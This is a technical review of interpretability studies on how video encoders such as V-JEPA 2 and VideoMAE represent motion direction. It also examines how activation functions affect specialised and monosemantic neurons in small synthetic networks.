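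To separate the two, they made pairs of clips. In a dynamic pair, both clips show the same events in different artistic styles, so colour and texture change while the movement stays the same. In a static pair, the clips have the same style, but one has its frames in random order. They averaged each unit's activation over the whole clip, then measured across the dataset how strongly these averages correlated between the two clips in a pair. A unit counts as dynamic if only its correlation for dynamic pairs is above 0.5, static if only its correlation for static pairs is, joint if both are, and residual if neither is.

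Most networks that process video in a single stream, including the transformers MViT and TimeSformer, had mainly static and joint units in their last layer. The main exception was FastOnly, a convolutional network that takes in frames at a high rate and had many purely dynamic units. Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022) extended the study in *Quantifying and Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal Networks* and found the same mix of static and joint units throughout the layers of the two transformers. They suggested that the way self-attention mixes information might prevent purely dynamic units from forming, but they didn't test this.

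They also report a percentage for each layer, which is easy to mistake for a count of units. It comes from the formula

share of factor F = exp(S_F) / [exp(S_static) + exp(S_dynamic) + exp(1)]

where S is the average correlation for that kind of pair. The last term comes from pairs of identical clips, whose correlation is 1. A layer whose dynamic correlation was 0 and whose static correlation was 1 would still get a dynamic share of 15.5 percent. We can work backwards from the published shares to the correlations behind them. The table does this for FastOnly and for SlowOnly, a related network that takes in frames at a lower rate, using the shares in the extended study.

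| Network and training data | Dynamic share | Static share | Correlation across styles | Correlation after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlowOnly, Kinetics-400 | 21.4% | 38.4% | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| SlowOnly, Something-Something-v2 | 23.6% | 32.6% | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| FastOnly, Kinetics-400 | 27.3% | 30.9% | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| FastOnly, Something-Something-v2 | 28.5% | 23.0% | 0.47 | 0.25 |

After training on Kinetics-400, a large collection of labelled action videos, SlowOnly's units respond almost identically to ordered and shuffled clips. Training on Something-Something-v2, where many actions differ only in their movement, makes the units much more sensitive to frame order. It is less clear whether this training also makes them better at ignoring style. The original study reported dynamic and static shares of 28.2 and 30.7 percent for SlowOnly on that dataset, which would imply a correlation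 across styles of 0.62 instead of 0.38.

A unit can count as dynamic in this sense without responding to motion. One example is the imaginary unit that is active when the ball is in the right half of the last frame. Changing the style doesn't move the ball, so the unit's activity would correlate strongly between versions of a video in different styles. Shuffling puts a different frame last, so the correlation between the original and shuffled videos would be lower, provided that balls often cross the centre line. A unit that is active whenever something is in the right half of any frame would count as joint. Kowal and colleagues describe a similar problem with shape, which they couldn't fully separate from motion because a moving object reveals its outline.

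The extended study also changed how many dynamic units a network had by switching off units at random during training, more often if they responded similarly to a clip and its shuffled copy. In one version of SlowOnly trained on clips from Something-Something-v2, the share of dynamic units in the final layer rose from 10.7 percent to as much as 80.0 percent, while accuracy stayed between 54.0 and 55.2 percent. Leavitt and Morcos similarly found that training could greatly change class selectivity in image networks with little effect on performance. A network with few purely dynamic units is therefore not necessarily bad at recognising motion.

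These networks are a limited guide to V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE, which learn without labels. Kim and colleagues made a related measurement on current encoders, though on whole token vectors and not single units. They took half the difference between the vectors for the same piece of video when the clip ran forwards and backwards, then divided its average squared length by the total variance of the vectors. The result is 0 if reversal changes nothing, and 0.5 if the vectors are as different as those of two unrelated clips. It was 0.064 for V-JEPA 2.1 Large and 0.502 for VideoMAE Large.

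Most of the information in V-JEPA's tokens thus survives reversing the video. That information may still include motion, because reversal leaves speed unchanged. A linear probe read the direction of time less accurately from VideoMAE than from V-JEPA, so VideoMAE's high value doesn't indicate a clean code for time direction. Reversal changes VideoMAE's vectors a great deal, but differently in each clip.

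### Stimuli that break the link

Several changes to the clips would distinguish a position unit from a direction unit. The table gives the R² for direction that each unit should have at 4 metres per second, as calculated for this report. The position unit is the one from the earlier example, and the direction unit's activation is cos θ. For the frozen and shuffled clips, direction means the direction in the original clip.

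| Clips | Position unit | Direction unit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.68 | 1 |
| Last frame repeated throughout | 0.68 | 0 |
| Same end points for every direction | 0 | 1 |
| Original clips played backwards | 0 | 1 |
| Frames in random order | about 0.2 | 0 |
| Moving texture in a fixed window | 0 | 1 |

Repeating one frame is the simplest control, but the choice of frame matters. Kim and colleagues repeated the middle frame of each clip to check that a model couldn't solve their tests of motion and speed from a single frame. The average accuracy of their smaller video-language model fell from 95.0 to 37.9 percent, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing. But an object that crosses the picture is near the centre in the middle frame, whichever way it is going. The first and last frames are more likely to reveal its direction, so both need the same test.

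To match positions, we could choose end points with the same spread for every direction, then work out where each ball has to start. The floor in the rolling-ball scenes extends 4 metres from the centre, and a ball at 4 metres per second travels 2.67 metres, so the end points would have to lie within about 1.3 metres of the centre to keep every path on the floor. A second set with matched starting points would catch units that respond to the ball's position in the first frame. We can't match positions in every frame, because together they determine the ball's motion.

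Playing the original clips backwards has much the same effect and needs no new rendering. The ball passes through the same places in the opposite direction. Each reversed clip ends where the original began, and the original starting points were unrelated to direction, so a unit that depends on the last frame loses its direction tuning. A unit that responds to direction itself keeps the same preferred direction. However, a unit that responds to the first frame would appear tuned to direction, because the reversed clips start where the originals ended. A ball rolling at constant speed without friction looks just as natural in reverse, but reversing everyday video can produce odd events, such as spilled water returning to a glass, and a unit may respond to the oddness. Mirroring alone doesn't help, because it flips position and motion together.

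Shuffled frames are harder to interpret. The ball still spends more time on the right if it was originally moving right, so a position unit keeps some of its tuning. A drop in R² from 0.68 to 0.2 could look like evidence for motion even if it happened only because a random frame replaced the last one. Shuffling also makes the ball jump around, which could disturb a unit for unrelated reasons. Since each token spans two frames, shuffling in blocks of two would preserve the small movements within each token but destroy the order between tokens. Comparing this with a full shuffle could help locate the source of a unit's tuning.

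Clips of moving textures contain no object. If random dots fill the frame and all drift the same way, with new dots entering as others leave, no single frame reveals the direction. But a drift of the whole picture also looks like a moving camera, and a unit that responds to it might not respond to a moving object. Showing the dots only inside a ball-sized window would produce local motion, and the window could stay still during each clip but appear at different places across clips. A unit that kept its preferred direction in these clips could hardly be responding to an object's position or appearance. A lack of response would be weaker evidence that a unit doesn't detect motion, because the encoders learned mostly from natural video, and a unit that detects the motion of real objects may not respond to a patch of dots.

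## What happens when the motion code is changed

A unit could pass all of these controls and still have no effect on the rest of the network. To find out whether an encoder uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see what else changes. Several studies from 2026 did this by altering attention, single axes of activation space or subspaces with many dimensions. None appears to have altered a single MLP neuron, and the steering experiments measured their effect with probes on the layer they changed.

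### Overwriting the axes that probes read

Joseph and colleagues tried to steer direction at layer 8 of V-JEPA 2 Large by editing the activations so that a probe would output a direction they chose. To find the axes to edit, they used the same sequence of probes as in their comparison of direction with plausibility, fitting each probe after removing the axes of the previous ones. To remove a probe's axes, they replaced the activations X with X − XQQᵀ, where the columns of Q are two perpendicular unit vectors that span the probe's sine and cosine weights.

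K probes give 2K perpendicular axes, which form the columns of a matrix V. An activation vector x has coordinates c = Vᵀx on these axes, and the rest of it is x − Vc. The steered vector is

x* = Vc* + (x − Vc)

where c* holds the coordinates at which all K probes predict the target direction. The probes read nothing outside these axes, so c* is the same for every clip. Steering therefore erases whatever the 2K coordinates held and writes in the same numbers each time. Any trace of the original direction in the rest of the vector survives.

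Joseph and colleagues trained the steering probes on 240 clips and a separate evaluation probe on 103 others. They steered those 103 clips towards 90 degrees. Before steering, the evaluation probe's readings were 82.9 degrees from the target on average. Steering with one to five probes left the error above 50 degrees, and steering with 20 reduced it to 11.9 degrees.

The main text gives more dramatic figures, with an error below 0.5 degrees using all the probes and above 80 degrees using one. The first figure probably doesn't come from the separate evaluation probe. If the same probes both determine c* and measure the result, an error near zero is guaranteed.

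The edit and the reading both take place at layer 8. No later layer processes the edited vector, so the experiment shows which axes a probe depends on but not which axes the encoder depends on.

### Does steering really need dozens of axes?

Joseph and colleagues conclude that the code for motion direction is high-dimensional. In the abstract of the ICML version, they write that changing the decoded direction takes "orders of magnitude more" dimensions than steering a language model, where one is often enough. But the number of dimensions needed depends heavily on how one chooses them.

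Suppose speed and brightness are uncorrelated and have equal variance. One neuron's activation is speed plus brightness, and another's is brightness alone. The best speed probe subtracts the second activation from the first, so its weights point along (1, −1). Removing that axis leaves only the sum of the two activations, which is speed plus twice the brightness. Speed still explains 20 percent of the variance of that sum, so a second probe would succeed and the count would reach two. Yet a change in speed moves the activations along a single axis, (1, 0). Removing that axis instead leaves only brightness, so no probe can recover speed.

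*LEACE* (2023), which introduced a method for erasing a concept from activations, shows that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the activations have zero covariance with the target. Direction, coded as a sine and a cosine, has two targets, so removing two axes is enough, however many neurons contribute. These are the axes along u and w in the earlier formula h = μ + u cos θ + w sin θ + n. The guarantee is exact only for the clips used to compute the covariance. If a probe treats the eight directions as separate categories, up to seven axes may need to be removed because, as *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) notes, the rank of the covariance is at most one less than the number of categories.

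Two axes should also be nearly enough for steering. Consider the edit

x* = x + (cos θ* − cos θ)u + (sin θ* − sin θ)w

The edit adds the average change in the activations when the ball's direction goes from θ to θ*. A linear probe that reads direction accurately from ordinary clips has to respond to that change, so it should read roughly θ* from the edited vector. The edit requires knowing each clip's original direction, which is known for synthetic clips. Joseph and colleagues instead overwrote the axes that the probes read, which can be quite different from the axes along which the activations change with direction.

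This may also explain why steering with a single probe worked so badly. When clips are scarce, two probes can fit the data with very different weights. If their weight vectors have equal length and are 80 degrees apart, an edit along the first vector that changes the first probe's output by 1 changes the second's by only cos 80°, or about 0.17. The evaluation probe had 1,024 weights for each output and only 103 training clips, so it could have fitted almost any labels on those clips. Its R² of 0.99 is therefore weak evidence of accuracy if it was measured on the same clips.

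Joseph and colleagues also report that changing only the ring of tuned MLP units did not steer direction effectively. This is the closest they came to intervening on individual neurons, although they changed the ring as a whole. The ring may still be important, because an MLP adds its output to a residual stream that already contains direction information from attention and earlier layers, and editing that output leaves the existing information in place.

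### Dimension counts from 14 to 400

The number of dimensions assigned to direction also varies between passages of the paper.

| Where the count appears | Stopping rule | Count for direction |
|---|---|---|
| Main text and its plot | R² below 0.3 | 40–50 in the zone, up to 80 near the output |
| Comparison with plausibility | R² below 0.1, or error above 80° | 14 at layer 2, 136 at layer 8, 400 in the last four layers |
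| Steering experiment | R² below 0.1 | 50 at layer 8 |

The difference is partly due to units. The plot counts probes, which the main text calls features, and each direction probe removes two dimensions. The stricter cutoff of 0.3 also ends the sequence sooner than 0.1 does.

But the two counts for layer 8 use almost the same rule on the same encoder. The 136 dimensions correspond to 68 probes, which would have been trained on about 313 clips under the stated 80/20 split of 392. In the steering experiment, the probes were trained on 240 clips, and the process stopped after 25 probes. Other details of the training may have differed, but a count that changes this much is hard to treat as a property of the encoder.

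If each of the 392 clips contributes one averaged vector, the clips differ along at most 391 dimensions, so at least 9 of the 400 dimensions would contain no differences between clips, including differences in direction. The methods text gives the range as 14 to 136 and leaves out the 400s.

Having fewer clips than dimensions can inflate the count even where it stays below that ceiling. With 313 training clips, there are at least 712 dimensions along which those clips don't differ. A probe's weights can point partly into these dimensions without changing its predictions on the training clips, and probes usually start from small random weights. Removing an axis that points mostly into these dimensions removes little of the signal, so the next probes succeed too. Scarce data also makes the probes do worse on new clips, which ends the sequence earlier and lowers the count. The count at a particular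 layer could therefore be too high or too low.

Joseph and colleagues also found that the direction probes' scores rise and fall in a sawtooth pattern along the sequence, while the speed probes' scores don't. They see this as a sign that the encoder stores direction in sine and cosine pairs. But each probe predicts both the sine and the cosine, and the procedure removes both axes together. Removing an axis also can't improve the best possible linear fit to the training clips, so any rise in the score must come from how well a particular probe trained or generalised.

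### An ablation 43 times stronger than chance

*Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents*, a workshop paper, both probed the motion code and removed it. Using the same 400 clips as for its probes, the study identified a direction subspace that occupies 57 percent of the latent dimensions in V-JEPA 2 Large. Ablating this subspace at layer 7 had an effect 43 times larger than ablating random directions. The ratio was 54 in V-JEPA 2 Huge and 5.3 on real video from Kinetics.

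The 57 percent would amount to 584 dimensions, again more than 400 averaged clips can span. It may instead be a count of coordinates. One of the study's methods, L1-regularised probing, pushes unneeded weights to exactly zero, and one can then count the rest. Such a count is a poor measure of dimensionality in the residual stream, because the coordinates there are arbitrary. For example, a single axis with equal weight on every coordinate would count as occupying 100 percent of them.

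The size of the ablation effect also suggests a smaller subspace. On average, a random subspace of 584 dimensions contains 57 percent of the squared length of any given axis, so removing it should also do considerable damage to the direction signal. A ratio of 43 would then be surprising, unless the measure barely changes until the signal is almost gone. The ratio is easy to explain if the study removed only a few axes. A single random axis captures on average only about a thousandth of the squared length of a direction axis, so removing almost any axis that carries direction would do far more damage.

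The study also measured how well a subspace carries over from one setting to another. The subspaces aligned only moderately, with a score of 0.35, but the ablation retained 99 percent of its effect. The study concludes that causal structure is more stable than its geometry. The subspaces may simply share a few important axes and differ in many unimportant ones, which would fit the inflated counts above.

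These results are good evidence that the identified subspace carries direction. The stronger claim that direction is a "causally functional" variable requires the ablation to affect something other than a readout of direction, such as the encoder's predictions about what happens next.

### One vector for plausibility

Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, steered a different quantity with far less effort. The encoder was the Base version of VideoMAE, which has 12 layers and 768 dimensions. Alam trained a linear probe to separate possible from impossible IntPhys clips and scaled its weight vector to length 1. Adding a multiple of this vector v to every token gives

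h* = h + αv

The probe classified all 72 test clips as impossible at α = 5 and as possible at α = −5.

Alam measured the effect with the same layer-5 probe that supplied the vector v. Adding αv to every token shifts the token average by αv, which must raise the probe's score for "impossible". With a large enough α, any linear probe tested this way will therefore label every clip "impossible". Half of the test clips were impossible, so the steered probe was right exactly half the time.

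Alam injected the vector at each layer in turn and measured its effect with a probe at layer 5. The vector flipped the probe's classifications when injected at layers 0 to 5, but never at layers 6 to 11. Alam concludes that the relevant representation is in the Physics Emergence Zone and earlier layers, but injections after layer 5 could not have reached the probe, wherever the representation was. The injections at layers 0 to 4 are more informative because they show that the vector can pass through several layers and still affect the probe.

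Alam's single vector for plausibility is compatible with Joseph and colleagues' dozens of axes for direction because the two experiments had different standards of success. Alam only had to push a yes-or-no score past a threshold. By that standard, one vector could also steer direction. If an edit added 10 to the sine output of a direction probe and left the cosine alone, the probe would read a ball moving right as arctan2(10, 1), or 84 degrees, and would read every other ball as within 6 degrees of straight up. This works because the same probe supplies the axis and reads the result, whereas Joseph and colleagues' test required the edit to change the reading of a separate probe.

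The dimension counts don't establish a real difference either. Alam's probes fell from 70 percent accuracy to near chance after two or three removals. Joseph and colleagues give about 20 features for plausibility in the zone, or 15 at layer 8 in their overlap analysis, but their probes started from a higher accuracy and had to lose more of it to reach chance. *MANCE* (2026), a later study of concept erasure, points out that the minimum removal for any binary label is one axis, and that a nonlinear probe can still recover the label after that from differences in how widely the two groups spread. An MLP neuron is also nonlinear, so the rest of an encoder could in principle use information that every linear probe misses.

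### Blocking attention to nearby tokens

Joseph and colleagues got their clearest effect by changing how the encoder computes direction. In the Physics Emergence Zone of V-JEPA 2 Large, they set attention to nearby tokens to zero and scaled up the remaining attention to compensate. In the table, a "square" is one 16-by-16-pixel patch and a "time block" is two frames.

| Tokens blocked | Direction R² | IntPhys accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
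|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Within 3 squares | 0.95 | 67.2% | 33.3% |
| Within 1 time block | 0.94 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Both of these sets | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |
| Within 3 time blocks | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |

Blocking either nearby squares or neighbouring times barely affects the encoder's information about direction, but blocking both nearly eliminates it. This suggests that the encoder can get this information in two ways. With nearby squares blocked, a token can still compare distant parts of the frame at neighbouring times. With neighbouring times blocked, it can still use nearby squares a little earlier or later.

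The combined setting is only loosely "local", though. It presumably blocks tokens that are near in space or near in time, since blocking only those near in both would remove less than either single setting. A token away from the edge of the frame would then lose between 36 and 47 percent of all 1,568 tokens. Joseph and colleagues compared spatial, temporal and combined blocking, but a better control would block the same number of distant tokens. ImageNet is also an easy test if the same photograph fills every frame, as is usual when a video encoder processes a still image, because each blocked token then has identical copies at other times.

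Direction and plausibility may share some attention heads and not others. Joseph and colleagues interpret the results as evidence of a shared mechanism for the two, but their figures are at least partly evidence against one. Blocking three time blocks reduces plausibility almost to chance (50 percent) but leaves direction at 0.83. The combined setting reduces direction to 0.14 but leaves plausibility at 61.7 percent, well above chance. If both quantities depended on a single computation, it would be hard to damage each so much more than the other.

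Unlike the edits to layer 8, this change passes through the encoder's own computations before a probe reads the result, so it is better evidence about how direction arises. It doesn't show whether single neurons represent direction, because it alters the input to every MLP neuron in and after the zone.

### Effects outside the encoder

A probe can read a quantity from an encoder even if nothing else uses that quantity. In *Which Way Did It Move?* (2026), a linear probe on a vision encoder's output distinguished four directions of motion with 99.8 percent accuracy. Accuracy was still 96.5 percent after the projector that passes this output to a language model, but the combined model's answers about direction were unreliable.

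Kim and colleagues found the same gap for speed and closed it by changing the language model's training. Their probe on V-JEPA usually identified the faster of two copies of a clip, but a language model trained on captions and ordinary questions scored 33.7 percent with the same features, no better than guessing. After training that included questions about altered copies of the same clips, the language model scored 92.8 percent. The frozen encoder was the same in both cases, so whether speed affected the answers depended on which features the language model had learned to use.

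Video generators allow a more direct test because an edit can visibly change the video. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) steers diffusion models, which generate video by gradually removing noise, along a probe's axis for rolling right. The test uses only random seeds that produce a ball rolling left without steering, then counts how often the ball rolls right with steering. Since the seed stays the same, a reversal must come from the edit. But the steering vector has separate values for every token, so a reversal wouldn't show that one axis, or one neuron, controls direction across the frame.

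V-JEPA 2 does not generate images, but researchers could use its predictor to see the effect of an edit. They could change the direction of motion encoded for an early part of a clip, run the remaining layers, and check whether the predicted vectors for later frames correspond to a different ball position.

### The missing experiment on single neurons

No published study appears to have ablated individual direction-tuned neurons in a video encoder and measured the effect on direction. The closest experiment used a transformer trained on recordings of brain activity. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) ablated groups of sparse autoencoder features tuned to drifting gratings at 0 degrees. Decoding accuracy fell substantially for gratings at 0 degrees and hardly changed for other orientations. The study tested groups of learned features rather than individual MLP neurons.

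The same experiment on neurons could help distinguish a neuron dedicated to one direction from a broadly tuned member of a population. In a hypothetical example, eight neurons have evenly spaced preferred directions. A fixed readout represents each neuron as an arrow that points in its preferred direction, with a length equal to its activation, and adds the arrows. In the broad version, each neuron's activation is 1 plus the cosine of the angle between the ball's direction and the neuron's preferred direction. In the narrow version, each neuron responds only to its preferred direction. The table shows the readings after ablating the neuron that prefers rightward motion.

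| True direction | Reading, broad tuning | Reading, narrow tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (right) | 0° | none |
| 45° | 68° | 45° |
| 90° | 104° | 90° |
| 135° | 138° | 135° |
| 180° | 180° | 180° |

If the neuron is narrowly tuned, ablating it destroys the reading for rightward motion, its preferred direction, and leaves the rest intact, much as in *Beyond Black Boxes*. With broad tuning, the reading for rightward motion is still correct, and the largest error in the table is at 45 degrees, so a researcher who tested only the preferred direction would wrongly conclude that removing the neuron had no effect.

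The readout has to stay fixed, because a new probe could recover every direction perfectly from the seven remaining broad neurons. Disputes over ablation in image networks showed how easily such redundancy can hide a unit's contribution. This redundancy would be a much bigger problem in V-JEPA 2 Large. In a layer of 4,096 broadly tuned neurons, removing one would shift this readout by at most about 0.04 degrees, far less than the evaluation probe's usual error of 4.9 degrees. Researchers could still measure the shift by comparing each clip's reading with and without the neuron, because the encoder gives the same output for the same clip every time.

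## Specialised and monosemantic neurons in small networks with known features

Small networks trained on synthetic data allow a cleaner test of single neurons than video encoders do, because the true features are known. Abedsoltan and colleagues used such networks and found that how often specialised neurons are also monosemantic depends heavily on the activation function.

### A task with 25 clusters

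Each input is a list of 60 numbers and belongs to one of 25 equally common clusters. The first 25 coordinates indicate the cluster. For an input from cluster c, coordinate c has mean 1 and the other 24 have mean 0, all with a standard deviation of 0.125. The next 25 coordinates have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every cluster. The network has to predict a number y, which in cluster c depends on just one of these:

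y = g_c(x₂₅₊c) + noise

Coordinate 26, for example, determines y in cluster 1 and is irrelevant in the other 24 clusters, although its values have the same distribution in all of them. The last ten coordinates never affect y. Depending on the cluster, g_c is a sine, a hyperbolic tangent, or one of the polynomials (t² − 1)/√2 and (t³ − 3t)/√6.

The network therefore has to identify which cluster an input belongs to and then use the right coordinate for that cluster. A rough analogy in video is recognising an object's type and then using the kind of motion that matters for that type.

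The networks have one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons and learn from 500,000 examples without cluster labels. Abedsoltan and colleagues compared four activation functions. With ReLU or GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, each neuron computes φ(w · x + b), as in the MLP block described earlier. With ReGLU or SwiGLU, each neuron multiplies two terms:

h(x) = φ(w_g · x + b_g) × (w_v · x + b_v)

The first term is called the gate. In ReGLU, φ is ReLU, so the gate can switch the neuron off completely. In SwiGLU, φ is the smooth function t/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which is close to zero for very negative inputs but does not reach it.

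### The two scores

Let μ_c be the vector with a 1 in coordinate c and 0 elsewhere, which is the mean of cluster c. Let v_c be the vector with a 1 in coordinate 25 + c, the cluster's predictive direction. The specialisation score of a neuron with incoming weights w is

S = max over c of √[(w · μ_c)² + (w · v_c)²] / ‖w‖

A neuron's score S is the length of its weight vector w projected onto a cluster's plane, divided by the full length of w, using the cluster that gives the highest value. A neuron counts as specialised if S is at least 0.9. A gated neuron has two weight vectors, and both must align with the same cluster.

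The monosemanticity score uses activations instead of weights. If c is the cluster to which the neuron is specialised,

M = E[h² | cluster c] / Σ_r E[h² | cluster r]

where E[h² | cluster r] is the average squared activation on inputs from cluster r. M is the share of the neuron's total "activation energy" that comes from its own cluster. If the neuron responded equally to all 25 clusters, M would be 1/25, or 0.04.

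Abedsoltan and colleagues report how many specialised neurons have an M above one half. This threshold is a lenient standard for monosemanticity, partly because squaring gives more weight to strong responses. A neuron with activation 5 on every input from its own cluster and 1 on every other input would have an M of 25/49, or 0.51, even though it responds to all inputs.

### A specialised neuron that responds to everything

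Consider an invented ReLU neuron with a weight of 1 on coordinate 1, 4 on coordinate 26, 1 on coordinate 60 and 0 on the rest, and with no offset. Coordinates 1 and 26 belong to cluster 1, and coordinate 60 is irrelevant to the task. The specialisation score is

S = √(1² + 4²) / √(1² + 4² + 1²) = 4.12/4.24 = 0.97

To find M, we need the average squared activation in each cluster. The neuron's input before ReLU follows a normal distribution with variance 1² × 0.125² + 4² + 1² = 17.02 in every cluster. Its mean is 1 in cluster 1 and 0 elsewhere. For a normal input with mean m and standard deviation s, the average squared activation after ReLU is

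(m² + s²) F(m/s) + m s f(m/s)

where F and f are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal. When m is 0, this is just half the variance, because ReLU removes the negative half. The result is 8.51 for each of the other clusters and 12.33 for cluster 1, so

M = 12.33 / (12.33 + 24 × 8.51) = 0.06

The neuron is active for about 60 percent of inputs from cluster 1 and 50 percent of inputs from any other cluster. Its weights point almost entirely at cluster 1, but its activity barely distinguishes that cluster from the rest, because most of its weight is on coordinate 26, which varies by the same amount in every cluster.

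If we swap the first two weights, so that coordinate 1 has a weight of 4 and coordinate 26 a weight of 1, and add an offset of −3, S is still 0.97, because it doesn't depend on the offset or on how the weight is divided between the cluster's two coordinates. But the input before ReLU now has a mean of 1 in cluster 1 and −3 elsewhere, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The average squared activations are 2.91 and 0.013, and M rises to 0.90.

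### How many neurons have both properties

Abedsoltan and colleagues counted only "active" neurons. They scored each neuron by multiplying the length of its incoming weight vector by the size of its output weight, then kept the smallest set of neurons that made up 99.9 percent of the total score. Gated neurons have two incoming weight vectors, so for these they used the geometric mean of the two lengths. The table gives averages over three training runs. Test error is the mean squared error on new inputs.

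| Activation | Active neurons | Specialised, of active | Mean M of specialised | M above ½, of specialised | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 15.7% | 0.65 | 65.7% | 0.054 |
| GELU | 431 | 77.7% | 0.44 | 45.7% | 0.023 |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44.3% | 0.95 | 95.6% | 0.012 |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 57.7% | 0.67 | 71.8% | 0.005 |

GELU networks have the highest share of specialised neurons and the lowest mean M. A typical specialised neuron in these networks gets more than half of its energy from clusters other than its own. ReGLU networks have a smaller share of specialised neurons, but almost all of those neurons are active mainly in one cluster.

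These percentages have different denominators. Multiplying them gives the approximate number of specialised neurons with an M above one half. The figures in the next table are calculated from the published averages and don't appear in the paper.

| Activation | Neurons with both properties | Share of active neurons | Share of all 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 401 | 10.3% | 9.8% |
| GELU | 153 | 35.5% | 3.7% |
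| ReGLU | 172 | 42.3% | 4.2% |
| SwiGLU | 103 | 41.4% | 2.5% |

ReLU networks have the most monosemantic neurons but the smallest share of them among active neurons. SwiGLU networks have the fewest, but their share is almost the same as that of ReGLU networks. A claim such as "ReLU networks have more monosemantic neurons" can therefore be true or false depending on whether it refers to the number or the share.

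The number of active neurons also depends on the 99.9 percent rule. To check the rule, Abedsoltan and colleagues removed the inactive neurons. In the ReLU network, the test error rose from 0.054 to 0.085, then returned to 0.054 after they refitted the output weights and the output offset. The removed neurons therefore contributed something, but the remaining ones could make up for it. This may be because the ranking ignores offsets. A neuron with small weights and a large offset adds nearly the same amount to every prediction, and a new output offset can replace that amount.

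The counts also leave out any neuron that responds to a single cluster but scores below 0.9 on S, because Abedsoltan and colleagues calculated M only for specialised neurons. The number of neurons that get most of their energy from one cluster could therefore be higher than the counts show.

More exclusive neurons don't go with better predictions here. SwiGLU has less than half the test error of ReGLU, although its specialised neurons are much less exclusive. These two gated networks can be compared with each other, but comparing their accuracy with that of the ReLU or GELU network isn't quite fair, because the gated networks have about twice as many incoming weights.

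### Comparison with random weights

Because there are 25 clusters, some neurons might align with one of them by chance. To find out how many, Abedsoltan and colleagues randomised the weights of each active neuron. They gave the part of the weight vector that covers the 25 cluster coordinates a random direction but kept its length, and did the same separately for the 25 predictive coordinates. This baseline preserves how much weight a neuron has on each kind of coordinate and removes only the match with a particular cluster.

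The randomisation was repeated 5,000 times for each trained network. Across all experiments, at most about 1 in 4 million randomised neurons reached an S of 0.9, compared with between 16 and 95 percent of neurons in the trained networks. At a looser threshold of 0.7, up to about 1 percent of randomised neurons and at least 29 percent of trained neurons qualified, so specialisation is clearly a result of training.

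The baseline for M is much weaker. It is 0.04, the score of a neuron that responds equally to every cluster, and isn't based on randomised neurons. The first invented neuron above exceeds it, with an M of 0.06. A better baseline would keep each neuron's weights in its own cluster's plane but randomise their direction within that plane, which would show how much exclusivity follows from specialisation alone.

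### The effect of the activation function

In the first task, every mean and every predictive direction has its own coordinate, which real features rarely do. Abedsoltan and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 50 clusters and only 40 coordinates, 20 for the cluster means and 20 for the predictive directions. Fifty directions can't all be at right angles in 20 dimensions. The means were unit vectors chosen to be far apart, and the predictive directions were random. In a third experiment, y depended on three directions in each cluster instead of one. The table shows the mean M of specialised neurons.

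| Activation | 25 clusters, separate coordinates | 50 clusters, overlapping directions | 50 clusters, three directions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.654 | 0.969 | 0.981 |
| GELU | 0.442 | 0.660 | 0.718 |
| ReGLU | 0.945 | 0.985 | 0.996 |
| SwiGLU | 0.665 | 0.655 | 0.588 |

M rose for three of the four activation functions, most of all for ReLU, although one might expect overlapping directions to make neurons less pure. It's hard to say why, because the second experiment also had less noise in the cluster coordinates, no irrelevant coordinates and, for ReLU and GELU, a higher learning rate. M can change far more from one task to another than between runs of the same experiment, where the variation is at most about 0.02.

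In all three experiments, ReLU has a higher M than GELU, and ReGLU has a higher M than SwiGLU. ReLU and ReGLU both have a hard cutoff at zero. Adding a gate has a less consistent effect. It raises M in every experiment when the function is ReLU, but with a smooth function, M rises in the first experiment, stays about the same in the second and falls in the third.

Abedsoltan and colleagues don't explain the difference, but there are at least two plausible reasons. The first is leakage, because GELU(−1) is about −0.16 rather than 0. If a neuron's activation is 1 in its own cluster and −0.16 in each of 24 others, M is only 0.62, because the small responses add up across clusters. Someone looking at that neuron's strongest responses would still call it clean.

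The second possible reason is that the outputs of neurons can cancel one another. For small inputs, GELU(t) is close to t/2 + 0.4t². Let r be a cluster's own coordinate and p its predictive coordinate. The difference GELU(p + r) − GELU(p − r) is then roughly r + 1.6rp, which is zero when r is 0. Together, the two neurons respond only in their own cluster, although each responds in every cluster. Both have an S of 1 and a low M. Leakage would mean that the low scores of GELU neurons are mostly an artefact of the measure, whereas cancellation would mean that the network spreads the recognition of a cluster over several neurons. Comparing the size of a neuron's responses inside and outside its cluster would help to distinguish the two explanations.

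### Why neurons specialise early in training

Abedsoltan and colleagues also prove, for a simplified version of the task, that neurons specialise. All clusters use the same cubic polynomial, every coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, and the neurons are ReLUs without offsets. Training follows the exact average gradient, as if there were unlimited data and infinitely small steps. The output weights start at zero and the incoming weights start very small.

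Under these assumptions, for almost any random start, every neuron's weights get arbitrarily close to a single cluster's plane within a finite time. Each neuron is equally likely to end up with any of the clusters. By the paper's formula, 196 neurons are enough to cover all 25 clusters with at least 99 percent probability.

The proof relies on the neurons hardly interacting while the network's output is still close to zero. Each neuron then moves towards weights that make its activation correlate more strongly with y. That correlation is a sum with one term per cluster, and each term contains the cube of the neuron's weight on the cluster's predictive direction. Because of the cubes, the sum is larger when the neuron's weight is concentrated on one cluster. A single weight of 1 contributes 1³ = 1, while two weights of 0.71, with the same combined length, contribute only 2 × 0.71³ ≈ 0.71.

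The cube comes from choosing a cubic polynomial. If y were equal to the predictive coordinate, the same derivation would give a sum of the weights themselves. Twenty-five weights of 0.2 would then contribute 5, five times as much as a single weight of 1, and early training would favour neurons that spread over all the clusters. The sine and hyperbolic tangent in the experiments have a strong linear part, so the theorem doesn't fully account for the specialisation found there.

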